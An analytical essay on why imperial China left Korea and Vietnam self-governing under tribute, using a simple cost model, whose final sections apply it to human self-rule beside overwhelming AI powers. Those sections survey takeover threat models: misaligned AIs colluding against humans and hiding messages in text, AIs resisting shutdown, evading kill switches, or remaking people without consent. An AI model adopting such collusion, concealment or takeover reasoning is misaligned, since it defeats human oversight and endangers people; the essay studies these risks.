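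Treaties also made formal deference less useful to the Qing. The Qing wanted the American treaty of 1882 to say that Korea was their vassal, but the American negotiator, Robert Shufeldt, refused. Gojong put the statement in a separate letter instead, and many Western diplomats treated it as irrelevant. Denny considered a state sovereign if it could make treaties, exchange ministers and declare war. By that test, an overlord who received tribute but did not interfere had no claim. The Qing therefore had good reason to take visible control, since no one outside the region still accepted bowing and using the Chinese calendar as proof of their authority.

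Li Hongzhang had hoped that international law would restrain the strong. In 1876, he compared it to a wine cup that keeps the wine within limits. The Japanese diplomat Mori Arinori answered that great decisions depended on the relative strength of nations, not on treaties.

The other powers' behaviour in Korea mostly supported Mori's view. When the Qing obtained low tariffs, Japan and Britain demanded equally good terms, with little concern for the revenue Korea would lose. In 1893 Yuan's assistant also rode his sedan chair to the audience hall, and the foreign diplomats boycotted the court until they could do the same. The Korean government first offered to build them a covered walkway, then in August 1894 let them all ride.

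By then China and Japan were at war. Japan won, and the peace treaty of 1895 ended Korea's tribute and made it formally independent. Korea now had the rank Denny had wanted for it, but that rank protected it for an even shorter time than deference to the Qing had. In 1907 Gojong sent three delegates to the peace conference at The Hague to protest against Japan's growing control of his country. Japan objected that only independent nations could attend, and the conference shut the delegates out. Japan annexed Korea three years later.

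## Why China held back

China left Korea and Vietnam to govern themselves for most of nine centuries, but it annexed Vietnam in 1407, absorbed Yunnan, and took control of much of Korea's public affairs after 1882. An explanation of its restraint has to account for these exceptions too. Scholars have proposed several explanations, and some are compatible because they concern different parts of the same decision.

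### The overlord's choice

Suppose an overlord can either accept a neighbour's deference or try to conquer the neighbour and rule it directly. He prefers deference when

*r* + *t* ≥ *pV* − *c*

On the left, *r* is the value of recognition to the overlord, and *t* is net tribute (the goods he receives minus his return gifts and the cost of feeding the embassies). On the right, *p* is the chance that an invasion succeeds, *V* is the value of direct rule, and *c* is the cost of conquering and holding the country. The values have to cover the same period, because most of the cost of an invasion comes at the start, while tribute arrives for generations.

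For example, let *V* = 10, *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 9. An invasion brings in 8 on average and uses up 9, so conquest is worth −1. China then does better by accepting deference, even if recognition is worth only 1 and there is no net tribute.

But this overlord would stay at home even if recognition were worth nothing. Recognition changes his decision only when conquest would gain him something, but no more than deference does. If *V* and *p* stay the same and *r* is still 1, that happens only when *c* is between 7 and 8. Below 7 he invades and above 8 he stays at home, whether or not the neighbour defers. Much of the disagreement about Kang's thesis is over how many real cases fell into that range.

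The net gain from tribute rarely decided China's policy. Womack points out that the exchange of goods with Vietnam was too small and too even to explain why China kept the arrangement going. The Ming and the Qing both took a lot from Korea early on, but later asked for less.

### What conquest cost

Hui thinks conquest was too great a strain on China, and that each dynasty discovered this by trying. Some of her best evidence is from before the Ming. The Sui dynasty repeatedly invaded the Korean kingdom of Goguryeo between 598 and 614. It took so much grain, labour and livestock from its own people, in years of flood and drought, that they rebelled. Goguryeo surrendered in 614, but by then the Sui dynasty was collapsing.

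The Tang dynasty resumed the war in 645 and destroyed Goguryeo in 668, as Hui recounts. Silla, a kingdom in the south of the peninsula, supplied food and men. But it then took the conquered land for itself, and the Tang were too busy fighting Tibetans and Turks elsewhere to stop it. The Tang won the war but could not keep the land, which is why *c* has to include the cost of holding a place. The Ming had to ship rice to their garrison in Vietnam, whereas Chinese settlers in Yunnan could grow it.

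Turchin compares China's decision about Korea and Vietnam to Rome's decision that Germania was not worth conquering. He thinks both countries were too far away for China to control comfortably. This explanation is more convincing for Vietnam than for Korea, because Seoul is much closer to Beijing than the capital of China's Yunnan province is.

The political scientist Alex Vuving, whom Hui quotes, describes the peace between China and Vietnam as "the institutionalization of the memories of war". Chinese officials cited past defeats to warn one another against intervening, and the Vietnamese cited the same battles to keep up their confidence. Memory matters in the inequality because an emperor can only act on the cost he expects. If Yongle expected Vietnam to cost 4, conquest looked worth 4 to him, more than any ordinary tribute. Twenty years later, his grandson's court had learned that the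 cost was nearer 9.

Dynasties did not always learn such lessons from their predecessors. The Tang attacked Goguryeo only 31 years after the last Sui campaign. Hongwu did learn from the Mongols' defeats and warned his descendants not to covet military glory, but his son ignored the warning.

The Vietnamese half of Vuving's claim needs some caution. Le Minh Khai, in *Discourses, Vietnamese Intellectuals and the Changing History of the Sino-Vietnamese Relationship*, traces the nationalist account of relations with China to the colonial period and thinks it developed fully only in the 1960s and early 1980s. Early in the twentieth century, Vietnamese intellectuals still called their country the Southern Kingdom, a name that placed it in relation to China. The Chinese half is better supported, because Ming officials brought up the occupation when they debated another war in the 1530s.

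### Enemies elsewhere

Yuan-kang Wang attributes China's restraint to weakness. He measures Ming power by troops and horses, grain production, the government's budget and deficits, and the number of rebellions at home. Hui reports that, by these measures, the Ming were weakest between 1549 and 1644, the period in which they withdrew from Korea.

Enemies elsewhere also raise *c*, because soldiers in Vietnam can't guard the northern border. Such enemies help explain why the Ming didn't invade Japan even when it openly refused to defer. Hongwu threatened Japan in 1376 by remarking that the crossing took only five days in a good wind. A Japanese prince wrote back in 1382 that the world did not belong to a single ruler. Hongwu was too busy with the Mongols to act. Yongle repeated the threat in 1418, when he was fighting both the Mongols and the Vietnamese, and he didn't invade Japan either.

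This explanation fits the Qing badly. By the end of the 1750s they had destroyed the Zunghars, their last strong rival on the steppe. They could then have turned on Korea but did not. When they entered Vietnam in 1788, it was to restore a king, with no apparent plan to annex his country. A century later the Qing were much weaker, yet they interfered in Korea more than they had for two hundred years. By then steamships had made intervention easier, and rival empires had made control of Korea more valuable. The inequality allows for both changes, but from weakness alone we would expect less interference.

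### Belief in rank

Kang argues that China held back because both sides understood and accepted how unequal states should behave. He told ChinaTalk that states, like people, don't normally look for the first chance to stab one another. Such beliefs could affect two terms of the inequality. An emperor who cares about rank values recognition more, which raises *r*. If he also thinks that a country properly belongs to somebody else, he gains less by taking it, which lowers *V*.

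Kang's own account of the Song dynasty shows how much beliefs about ownership could matter. The Song were so determined to recover sixteen northern prefectures, lost to the neighbouring Liao state, that they paid too little attention to the Mongols and even tried to ally with them. Womack thinks the Ming stopped regarding Vietnam as a lost province after 1427. But in his account a damaging defeat changed their minds, so this change in belief was partly a result of high *c*.

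Yuan-kang Wang goes further and argues that rank itself followed power. *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) usefully covers the tenth to thirteenth centuries, when China did not dominate the region. It finds that the Song treated the equally strong Liao as formal equals until 1125. After 1127 the weakened Song became a vassal of the Jin, the Jurchen state to their north. Chinese doctrine allowed only one emperor, a Chinese one, but the Song accepted a lower place when they had to. This is strong evidence that power decided who ranked first. It is less informative about whether an agreed ranking kept the peace afterwards, which is Kang's main interest.

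Agreed ranks were least useful when the balance of power was changing. According to a review of Kang's book from the USC US-China Institute, the tribute system could recognise such a change only through war, and this caused many of the wars of the Song period. Korea had the same problem in 1636, when it refused to recognise Hong Taiji as emperor. Kang's claim therefore fits best where one very large state has much smaller neighbours and no rival.

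Belief in rank could also start wars. Suppose an insult adds 3 to the value of conquest, because the emperor wants to protect his standing by punishing it. With *c* = 9, conquest is now worth 2 instead of −1, and he invades a neighbour he would otherwise have ignored. A timely apology removes the extra 3. The Mạc surrender of 1540 fits this pattern, since Jiajing had noticed Vietnam only because it had failed to congratulate him. In such cases deference protected the weaker country, but from a danger that the ranking had helped to create.

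### What the emperor gained at home

Park argues that recognition from abroad could also strengthen an emperor's standing with his subjects. Strange (2024), in *Legitimacy and Hegemony in Late Imperial China*, finds that new emperors, especially those who had come to power irregularly, put a lot into tribute relations, most often with the foreign courts whose recognition mattered most. His main example is Yongle, who had overthrown his nephew.

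Yongle fits this explanation of peace poorly, because he needed recognition more than most emperors and still annexed Vietnam. A ruler with a doubtful claim to the throne can impress his subjects by receiving embassies or by winning a war, so his insecurity raises both *r* and *V*. He may also find it harder to overlook an offence like the killing of Thiêm Bình. Hong Taiji also wanted recognition, and he invaded Korea twice to get it. The emperor's domestic needs explain why he wanted deference, but they led to peace only when the neighbour was willing to give it.

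Womack suggests a less personal benefit. Vietnam could never have conquered China, but a hostile Vietnam would have tied down troops and money that China needed elsewhere and, in the worst case, could have left China open to a more dangerous enemy. Part of *r* was therefore the troops and money that a quiet border freed, which mattered most when China faced a threat from the north. Womack and Yuan-kang Wang agree on this point more than their different terms suggest.

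### What the lesser court gained

Lee's *China's Hegemony* considers the choices of China's neighbors. It argues that Korean and Japanese leaders accepted, defied or challenged Chinese hegemony at different times, depending on what would help them against rivals at home, and that this hegemony did not come only from China's army or Confucian culture. The Diplomat's *The One Important Ingredient for Regional Hegemony That China's Still Missing* (2018) discusses the book and quotes Yuanchong Wang, who sees a weaker state's acceptance of a hegemon as a continuation of that state's own political struggles.

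In 1401 the shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu wrote to the Ming as "subject, the king of Japan", because he wanted the profits of tribute trade to fund his struggles at home. Later Japanese leaders condemned him for it. In Korea, domestic politics also gave Prince Suyang a reason to court the Ming and Injo a reason to defy the Qing.

Lee explains well why deference was on offer and why it sometimes stopped, but she says less about why the emperor was satisfied with it. The Hồ had an invested king in 1403 but lost their country four years later, and Yunnan's chieftains also valued their titles as protection against local rivals. Her argument helps explain China's restraint mainly by showing why *r* would be more dependable, since a king who needs the emperor's seal to rule at home will probably keep sending embassies.

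The same domestic politics could bring in Chinese armies. In 1406, 1537 and 1788, the losing side in a Vietnamese power struggle appealed to the Chinese court, which either invaded or prepared to. Kang and colleagues cite David Cunningham's theory that an overlord prevents civil war because rebels expect him to intervene against them. The theory does not seem to fit Vietnam, where the chronicle that Kang and colleagues use lists 100 internal revolts in four centuries. Chinese intervention was probably too rare and too slow to deter most rebels.

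### Living with inequality

Womack explains China's restraint by both the burden of war and Vietnam's deference. Even after repeated wars, China could not permanently defeat Vietnam, but Vietnam could not stop it from trying again and so needed its goodwill. Vietnam was fighting for its survival and would accept losses that made no sense for China. With only a limited interest in Vietnam, China needed to avoid a war that was not worth winning.

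Each side could then show through ritual that it accepted this. China could leave the border lightly guarded when Vietnam deferred, and the Vietnamese king did not have to keep his country constantly ready for war once China recognised him. Womack also thinks that, through the embassies, a group of senior Vietnamese came to know Beijing well and would have considered an alliance against China reckless.

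Both sides had to be tactful enough that the stronger didn't take offence or the weaker take revenge. After the Tây Sơn defeated the Qing, they sent a double of their ruler to Beijing, and the Qing treated him as a guest of honour at the Qianlong emperor's eightieth birthday celebrations. The arrangement's weakness was that the two courts could not openly negotiate as equals. Vietnam petitioned and China graciously replied, while people on the border settled practical matters through small confrontations.

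Zhou Fangyin made a similar argument using game theory. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Tributary System* (2011) describes tribute as a self-enforcing arrangement, in which each side keeps to it because breaking it would leave that side worse off. Song welcomes this as a correction to older accounts in which China imposed the system on everyone else. The inequality at the start of this section is half of such an arrangement, which also requires the lesser court to prefer tribute and humiliation to the danger of refusing them.

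Womack's account best fits Vietnam after 1427. It fits Korea less well, because Korea had no recent victory over the Ming or the Qing to make them cautious. Korea lost completely in 1637, yet the Qing still left Injo's government in place.

### The commitment problem

A lesser court also had to wonder whether an emperor who left it alone this year would do the same next year. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why such uncertainty can lead to fighting. War is wasteful, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning, and a war would use up resources worth 10 on each side. The stronger expects 70 from fighting and the weaker expects 10. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger between 70 and 90. They may still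 fight if one of them can't make a believable promise to respect the division later.

Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which showed that the danger of war is greatest just before a large, rapid shift in power. If the stronger state will soon be stronger still, it can later demand a new division, whatever it promises now. The weaker state may prefer to fight at once, while it still has some chance.

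Some concessions cause such a shift themselves. A king who sends silk and a respectful letter is as hard to conquer as before. If he gives up fortresses or lets the emperor choose his heir, he lowers *c* for the next demand. The chieftains of Yunnan had to make the second kind of concession when the Ming began to register their heirs, and direct rule became easier to impose. Korean and Vietnamese kings mostly conceded words, gifts and ceremonies. The main exception was Korea in 1637, which also had to supply hostages and troops.

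Kang and colleagues say they do not address how China's promise became credible, but they cite John Ikenberry, who argues that a powerful state can reassure others by binding itself to agreed rules and institutions. However, no institution in China could bind a determined emperor. Yongle, for example, ignored Hongwu's list of countries not to invade.

Korea's reaction to the invasion of Vietnam suggests that attacking one loyal tributary would not have cost an emperor the recognition of the others. Joseon strengthened its fortifications, but it also formally adopted *sadae*. An emperor who noticed this might have concluded that invading one neighbour made another more respectful, so concern for his reputation might not have restrained him.

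It is also possible that China's promise hardly mattered. When conquest is worth −1, the emperor isn't tempted to invade, and the weaker court only has to trust him to see his own interest. The court is safe in this way only while the cost of conquest, *c*, stays high. If new ships or a local ally reduce *c* from 9 to 4, conquest is worth 4, and recognition worth 1 is no longer enough to restrain him, however many embassies have come before.

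### Can belief and cost be separated?

The table lists the explanations with the cases that support each best and those that count against it.

| Explanation | Terms it affects | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides believed in the ranking | Higher *r*, lower *V* | Early Joseon's strict rites at home | Annexation of Vietnam, 1407; Korean contempt for the Qing after 1644 |
| The emperor needed recognition at home | Higher *r* | Yongle's investment in tribute | Yongle's war in Vietnam; Hong Taiji's wars in Korea |
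| Conquest was costly, and officials remembered | Higher *c*, lower *p* | Ming withdrawal from Vietnam, 1427 | Qing expedition to Vietnam, 1788; Korea after 1637 |
| China was weak or had enemies elsewhere | Higher *c*, lower *p* | Tang loss of Korea; Ming departure from Korea, 1598 | Qing restraint after the 1750s; Qing control in Korea, 1882 |
| Each side managed the other's fears | Higher *r*, from a quiet border | Vietnam after 1427 | Korea in 1637, after a complete defeat |
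| The lesser court needed recognition | More dependable *r* | Gia Long; Prince Suyang | The Hồ, invested in 1403 and invaded in 1406 |

Chinese officials often gave these reasons together. When Tang Zhou argued against invading Vietnam, he cited Hongwu's order, the expense and the northern border. Any one of these might have been his real reason, and he might have added the others to persuade colleagues.

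Hendrik Spruyt makes a broader objection in the Harvard Journal of Asiatic Studies that Kang's method can't show that Chinese hegemony rested mainly on culture, because that would require comparing more periods and regions. The cases here allow a rough comparison. Vietnam after 1427 and Japan after 1621 would both have been hard to conquer, and both kept their self-rule, though only Vietnam deferred. Yunnan's chieftains also deferred, but they were easier to replace, and most of them lost their self-rule.

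In these three cases, self-rule was associated with how hard a country was to conquer, not with whether it deferred to China. One objection is that we may call a country hard to conquer just because nobody conquered it. Yuan-kang Wang partly avoids this problem by counting troops, grain and money, which he can do without knowing whether China invaded.

Korea after 1637 is the best candidate for a case in which recognition kept China from ruling directly. The Qing had already invaded Korea and held its king. Their war with the Ming explains why they did not want to govern Korea at first, but not why they left it alone for more than two centuries. Perhaps Korean recognition was unusually valuable to them, because many people considered the Qing barbarian conquerors and Korea had the best reputation of any tributary. That would fit Strange's finding about irregular rulers and high-value partners.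 It would not support the idea of a shared belief, because many Koreans despised the Qing while they bowed to them. The Qing also had less to gain from direct rule, because Korea was already sending them goods and soldiers.

Recognition may also have made both sides less afraid. Kang and colleagues find few signs that Vietnam armed against China, and Womack's account may explain why it did not need to. Fewer soldiers on a border also mean fewer clashes that either court might mistake for the start of a war. But a neighbour who stops preparing for war becomes easier to conquer. If *c* falls from 9 to 6, conquest is worth 2, more than recognition, which is worth 1. Such trust is safe only if the stronger side has also come to want the country less or value its deference more.

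Korea ran this risk in the sixteenth century. Turchin writes that long peace had left it with fewer than 1,000 soldiers when Hideyoshi invaded. That figure is surely too low, but the country was badly unprepared. The Ming had not taken advantage of this, which supports Kang's argument, although Yuan-kang Wang could reply that they were too weak to try. Korea's good relations with China had done nothing to discourage Hideyoshi from attacking.

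## Could formal deference buy humans self-rule from AI powers?

Some researchers expect AI to produce powers far stronger than everyone around them. The weaker parties would then face roughly the same problem as the Korean and Vietnamese kings, who had to run their own affairs beside an empire they could not beat.

Writers on AI have looked to history for parallels, often grim ones. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), argues that a smarter and better-organised newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, then locks in a system that the earlier inhabitants cannot undo. This pattern fits Yunnan well, but not Korea or Vietnam. No published work seems to apply the tributary relationship to AI, so critics have not yet had a chance to test the comparison drawn here.

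An "AI power" could be a state, perhaps the United States or China, whose AI gives it overwhelming strength. It could also be a group of AI systems with their own goals and the means to pursue them. Deference is more likely to succeed with a state, because people would still run it and would want some of the things emperors wanted.

### When conquest is cheap

In the model, the overlord accepts deference when recognition and net tribute are worth at least as much to him as conquest (*pV* − *c*). The table shows the historical example first, then the same choice for an overlord as strong as an AI power.

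| Case | Chance of success | Value of direct rule | Cost | Value of conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, as the Ming court saw it after 1427 | 0.8 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| The same country, once a local ally or better ships cut the cost | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| AI power, valuable territory | 0.99 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| AI power, territory of little use | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| AI power, territory of almost no use | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0 |

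The numbers are invented, but they show how much depended on cost. Recognition was worth 1 in the historical example, but recognition and tribute together would have to be worth 9.4 to protect valuable territory from this AI power.

If recognition is still worth only 1 and there is no tribute, deference changes the AI power's decision only when direct rule is worth between about 0.5 and 1.5. Above that range, the AI power takes over despite the deference, and below it, the AI power has no reason to take over anyway. Humans therefore have to hope that the AI power values recognition highly or has little use for what they have.

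### Weaker states beside a state with superior AI

In a 2026 essay on middle powers, Forethought, a research organisation, asks how countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could cope with a United States that has superintelligence. In its example, the US might produce 99% of the world's output. The essay covers most of the conditions that mattered in the historical bargain, but it does not argue for tribute. Its author lives in Britain and does not want the country to become a "supplicant" of the US.

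Such countries are already under pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the US and China command over 90% of global computing power, and cites South Korea as a middle power under pressure to align with one of them. Korea was once in a similar position between the Ming and the Manchus, though it now has a key place in the supply chains that both the US and China use.

A state would probably still value recognition, because its leaders have voters or rivals to worry about and foreign support can help them at home, as it helped some emperors. Forethought proposes that middle powers back American foreign policy with diplomatic and military support, which would give the US a reason to keep them strong. This support would be more valuable to the US than a ceremony, but middle powers would give up more control over their own foreign policy. Korean and Vietnamese kings could usually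 bow to the emperor and still conduct their own relations with other neighbours.

The US might also gain little from direct rule. In Forethought's optimistic case, it could become as rich and secure as it liked without governing anyone else, so it would lose little by giving up the option. That is plausible for annexation, but a country can lose much of its self-rule without being annexed, as Korea did after 1882. A government whose tax office, hospitals and army ran on American AI would find it hard to refuse American advice.

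Forethought wants middle powers to build factories, robots and semiconductor plants, and to maintain nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, rather than rely on American goodwill. Later they should demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the US cut off their access to AI. These measures would all make domination harder, and Vietnam was safest from the Ming when the Ming expected another war to be expensive. But the US would have every reason to find a way round the kill switches, and superintelligence would help it do so.

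The middle powers' main leverage over the US is its rivalry with China. Because the US might need their help to win the AI race, they could ask for access to frontier AI in return, and threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the US refused. Imperial China sometimes left its neighbours alone because it had enemies elsewhere, but in the 1880s rival empires gave the Qing a reason to tighten their hold on Korea. Similarly, if the US government believed South Korea might switch sides, it could decide to control the country's chip industry instead of bargaining for its loyalty. Threatening to switch sides is also hard to reconcile with deference, which worked partly by reassuring the overlord that the lesser court didn't want to ally with anyone else.

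AI would make it harder for weaker states to hide their affairs from stronger ones. Vietnam's rulers could call themselves emperors at home partly because border officials controlled much of the news that reached Beijing. AI could read a foreign country's newspapers, laws and official speeches as they came out, without relying on border officials. A government using it would no longer miss things by accident, though it could still choose to overlook them, as the Qing did with Minh Mạng's new title.

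Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers rich. Forethought points out that AI creates economic value only when combined with things like factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted suppliers. Most of these are outside the US. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the benefit should go to the countries that use AI rather than to the companies that make it. This is a good argument about the early years, but it weakens as AI and robots replace the workers and experts it depends on.

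The leverage also runs out as the US gets further ahead and has less need for other countries' chips or diplomatic support. Forethought therefore proposes that middle powers use their leverage early to get a lasting guarantee, in the form of a superintelligence that refuses to help the US crush them. This guarantee would be like Hongwu's list of countries not to invade, except that it could enforce itself.

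A guarantee of this kind binds only if the Americans cannot get out of it. They could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, pass new laws or bomb its data centres. To rule all this out, the essay concedes, the US would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently. Other countries would also have to check that it had done so, which the essay compares to judging who would win a civil war. If the plan worked, the middle powers would no longer depend on American restraint, but they and the Americans would both depend on an AI that nobody could overrule.

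### Humans beside AI systems that act for themselves

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. In that model, the room for compromise equals the share of resources that a war would destroy. If an AI power has a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys only 0.5% of the resources, it expects to get about 98.5% by fighting, and humans expect about 1%. That leaves 0.5% to bargain over.

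Goldstein sets such lopsided cases aside. He considers only AI with roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap widens, and he thinks strategic models do not apply to humans stepping on anthills. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* is more hopeful, arguing that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. But that claim concerns cases where both sides are powerful, so it too offers little evidence about the case in which humans would most need deference to work.

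Goldstein thinks peace would be hard to keep even between rough equals. AI systems could grow stronger, sometimes suddenly, as they got more data and computing power, and they might start to improve themselves. Humans who expected to be much weaker than AI systems in ten years might attack while they could still win, and AI systems that foresaw this might strike first. Korea and Vietnam seldom faced such a sudden shift in power before the age of steamships, because China had long been much larger than they were.

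Some concessions would shift power by themselves. Goldstein's examples are giving up an off-switch and granting an AI the right to improve itself. If humans gave up the ability to switch an AI power off, its next demand would be harder to refuse, as it was for the chieftains who let the Ming register their heirs.

The two sides might also disagree about who would win. Goldstein notes that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that there is no record of earlier wars between humans and AI. Ming officials debating another war in Vietnam could remember a past defeat, but an AI power would have none to remember. It might overestimate how hard it would be to take over. That would help humans for a while, but a more capable system would presumably correct the mistake.

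One of Goldstein's proposals is to give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides have a clear border to respect. The Yalu River served a similar purpose for Korea and the Ming. But AI's data centres may be inside human cities, and distance does not weaken software as it weakened armies marching to Hanoi. A border would help mainly if the AI power wanted its own territory and was content to stay there.

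AI systems could be better than emperors at keeping promises. Hongwu could not make his son respect his list of countries not to invade. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might become competent and coordinated enough to stop their values drifting, even in distant descendants. If so, a minimal concern for humanity would last indefinitely, and solving the commitment problem would depend on whether the first such systems had that concern. This would be hard to check because, as Goldstein points out, humans have little insight into how AI systems reach decisions.

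In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their agents had done things they weren't authorised to do, but this is very weak evidence about whether a future AI power would want recognition, tribute or territory.

### What would an AI power want from humans?

Unlike an emperor, an AI system has no obvious subjects to impress with recognition from abroad. In its early years it might well want humans to recognize its property and contracts, since humans own the computers and run the power stations. It would have less reason to want this once it could run them itself.

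An AI trained to seek human approval might value recognition for its own sake, and training might make that desire stronger than any emperor's. But giving the AI recognition might not secure self-rule, because it might find it easier to alter people so that they felt grateful than to leave them alone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers the possibility that an AI would modify people, without their informed consent, until they were effectively different people.

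Tribute might matter more than recognition. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which humans produce. It can take everything now, but humans will then produce less. Or it can tax them, taking less each time but leaving them enough to keep working. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets each period from a tax. If δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one, it prefers to tax when

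δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, with *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the AI taxes humans if a unit of zinc next period is worth at least half as much to it as a unit now. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than this because it has no natural lifespan. He borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an interest in keeping it productive.

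The argument depends on *s* being low, meaning that the AI needs humans to produce the zinc. If it could mine the same land with its own machines and get 8 each period, it would take everything at once and then earn more than it would from the tax. Patience would not change that, and might even make the AI more willing to pay for the machines, because it would value the later returns more. Chinese settlers gave the Ming a similar alternative in Yunnan, but not in Vietnam.

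Thompson replies that an AI could still gain by leaving the zinc to humans, even if it were better at mining, because its time might be worth more elsewhere. This is comparative advantage. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

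They also explain when the principle fails. Humans need energy to live, so if energy is what limits the AI, it does better to do the work itself than to spend energy keeping humans alive, and it has an incentive to seize the power supply. If the limit is computer chips, which humans can live without, trade can continue even with an AI that is better at everything. Whether direct rule would be unrewarding therefore depends partly on which resource runs short, and nobody knows that yet.

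Even if Thompson is right, taxation is a poor substitute for the self-rule that Korean and Vietnamese kings had. In his model, the AI decides how much to take and humans make no decisions. He accepts that the AI might become a "rational slave-owner", which would keep people healthy and educated if this made them more productive. His model gives a reason to expect that humans would survive under a patient AI, and perhaps live tolerably, but not that they would choose their own laws.

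### Could law and trade make respect pay?

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which is almost the reverse of deference. They are concerned with AI that has roughly human abilities, which today's law treats as property. Its owners can switch it off or reprogram it, so it has reason to resist them, and they have reason to act first.

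In their model, each side gets 5,000 if it attacks while the other does nothing, and 1,000 if both attack. An ordinary trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Courts can enforce these small contracts, but not an agreement never to fight, because if either side broke it there might be no court left and nobody to sue.

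The authors leave out discounting and write that it would generally just require more trades. With their numbers, that is true only if the discounting is very slight. If the value of each trade falls by more than 0.06% from the one before, all future trades together never add up to 5,000. Trades that grow more valuable over time would help, but the result is more fragile than it looks.

They also reject a human promise not to shut AI systems down, which resembles a guarantee of self-rule. They argue that this promise would not be credible, because it would benefit the AI only by making humans worse off, and humans might break it once they stood to gain from doing so. The same reasoning applies when the AI is the stronger side. Its promise to respect human self-rule would be believable only if self-rule made humans more useful to it, or if it cared about keeping such promises.

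Self-rule might make people more useful to an AI. Thompson notes that rulers sometimes limit their own powers to encourage investment, and that an AI might accept a fixed tax rate or fair procedures for the same reason. People work harder when they expect to keep what they earn. But the AI would have no economic reason to protect anything that did not raise output, such as elections or a national religion.

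Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an AI that could attack while losing almost nothing and that gained nothing from trade. They think only an extremely powerful AI would be in that position. It would need weapons that killed quickly and left everything else intact, so that humans could not destroy their own resources in revenge. With a weaker AI, trade protects humans as the burden of conquest once protected Vietnam, by ensuring that an attack would leave the stronger side worse off.

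### Would rival AIs protect humans or share them out?

Several AI powers might restrain one another. In another version of Thompson's model, humans can move some of their production from one AI's territory to a rival's. Each AI then takes less so that they will stay. The clans of Mahu had a similar way out when they retreated into the mountains beyond the court's reach, but most chieftains could not move their lands.

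*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 essay, argues that AI systems with conflicting goals would probably cooperate against humans. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, and a "misaligned" AI has goals its makers did not want.) The AIs might reason similarly enough to predict one another's actions. They might inspect one another's code, or agree to build a joint successor that pursued all their goals in fixed proportions. They might also hide messages in ordinary text. Humans could do none of these things, so they could not join the bargain.

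The essay argues that a more ordinary mechanism would be enough. In its example, a clever member of a small tribe tries to play two rival colonial nations off against each other. The nations hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe, but they also talk to each other much more often. Each time they meet, they can make offers and trade favours without the tribesman there to make a better offer, and they eventually reach an agreement at his expense.

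Korea's history supports this. The Ming in the 1590s and the Qing in 1885 both negotiated over Korea with Japan, a bitter rival, without giving the Koreans a say. Korea did not always lose as a result, since the 1885 agreement removed two foreign armies.

One reader of the essay replied that AI systems partly aligned with human values could form a coalition around humanity, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. Such a coalition would require some AIs to care about humans, but the essay is about a world in which none do.

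Thompson's reply, two years later, works even if all the AIs collude. A group of AIs that acted as one would control all human output, so it would have the strongest reason to tax that output instead of destroying it. If he is right, humans facing such an alliance would lose their bargaining power but would probably survive. This conclusion still depends on the AIs needing what humans produce.

Thompson also considers AIs with no secure claim on future output, each of which gets only one chance to take something. Humans could respond by producing only what they need to live on, leaving nothing to steal. An AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance. But he treats humanity as a single player. Billions of people would have to give up most of their income at once, and anyone who stopped cooperating could make a deal with the AI first. Vietnamese rebels had a simpler task, yet they failed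 to unite for most of twenty years.

### Keeping human affairs out of sight

An AI power would be even harder to hide from than a state that used AI, and it would have a stronger reason to look, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build another. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that taking humans apart for materials would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt to build a competitor. On this view, an AI power would see human independence as a danger in itself.

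Respectful letters would not remove this danger, any more than Taejo's letters removed Hongwu's worry about Korea's army. If humans wanted an AI power to leave them alone, they would probably have to give up the right to build advanced AI and accept inspections to prove it. That might be a good bargain, since people could keep their own courts, schools and elections. But the inspectors would see a great deal, and the AI power would decide which research counted as dangerous.

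### If restraint costs almost nothing

The best hope for human self-rule may be that an AI power would have so many resources that it would barely miss what it left to humans. If it spread through the solar system, it could collect almost all the Sun's energy and still leave the Earth its sunlight, which is only about one part in two billion of the total. Any Chinese emperor who left Korea alone gave up a far larger share of what he could have taken.

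Critics of this argument answer that the AI power would still lose something, however little, by leaving humans their land and sunlight. The model of the overlord's choice supports their answer, because the overlord's total wealth does not appear in it. If humans offer nothing that the AI power values, and it can take their land and sunlight at a profit, it does so however rich it already is. The AI power's wealth helps humans only if it places some value on what they want.

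That value could be very small. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a 2024 discussion, measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weaker agents get what they want. An AI power that would give up a millionth of its resources could spare the Earth's sunlight about two thousand times over. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that even minimal concern would be enough if keeping humans alive took very few resources and carried no risk.

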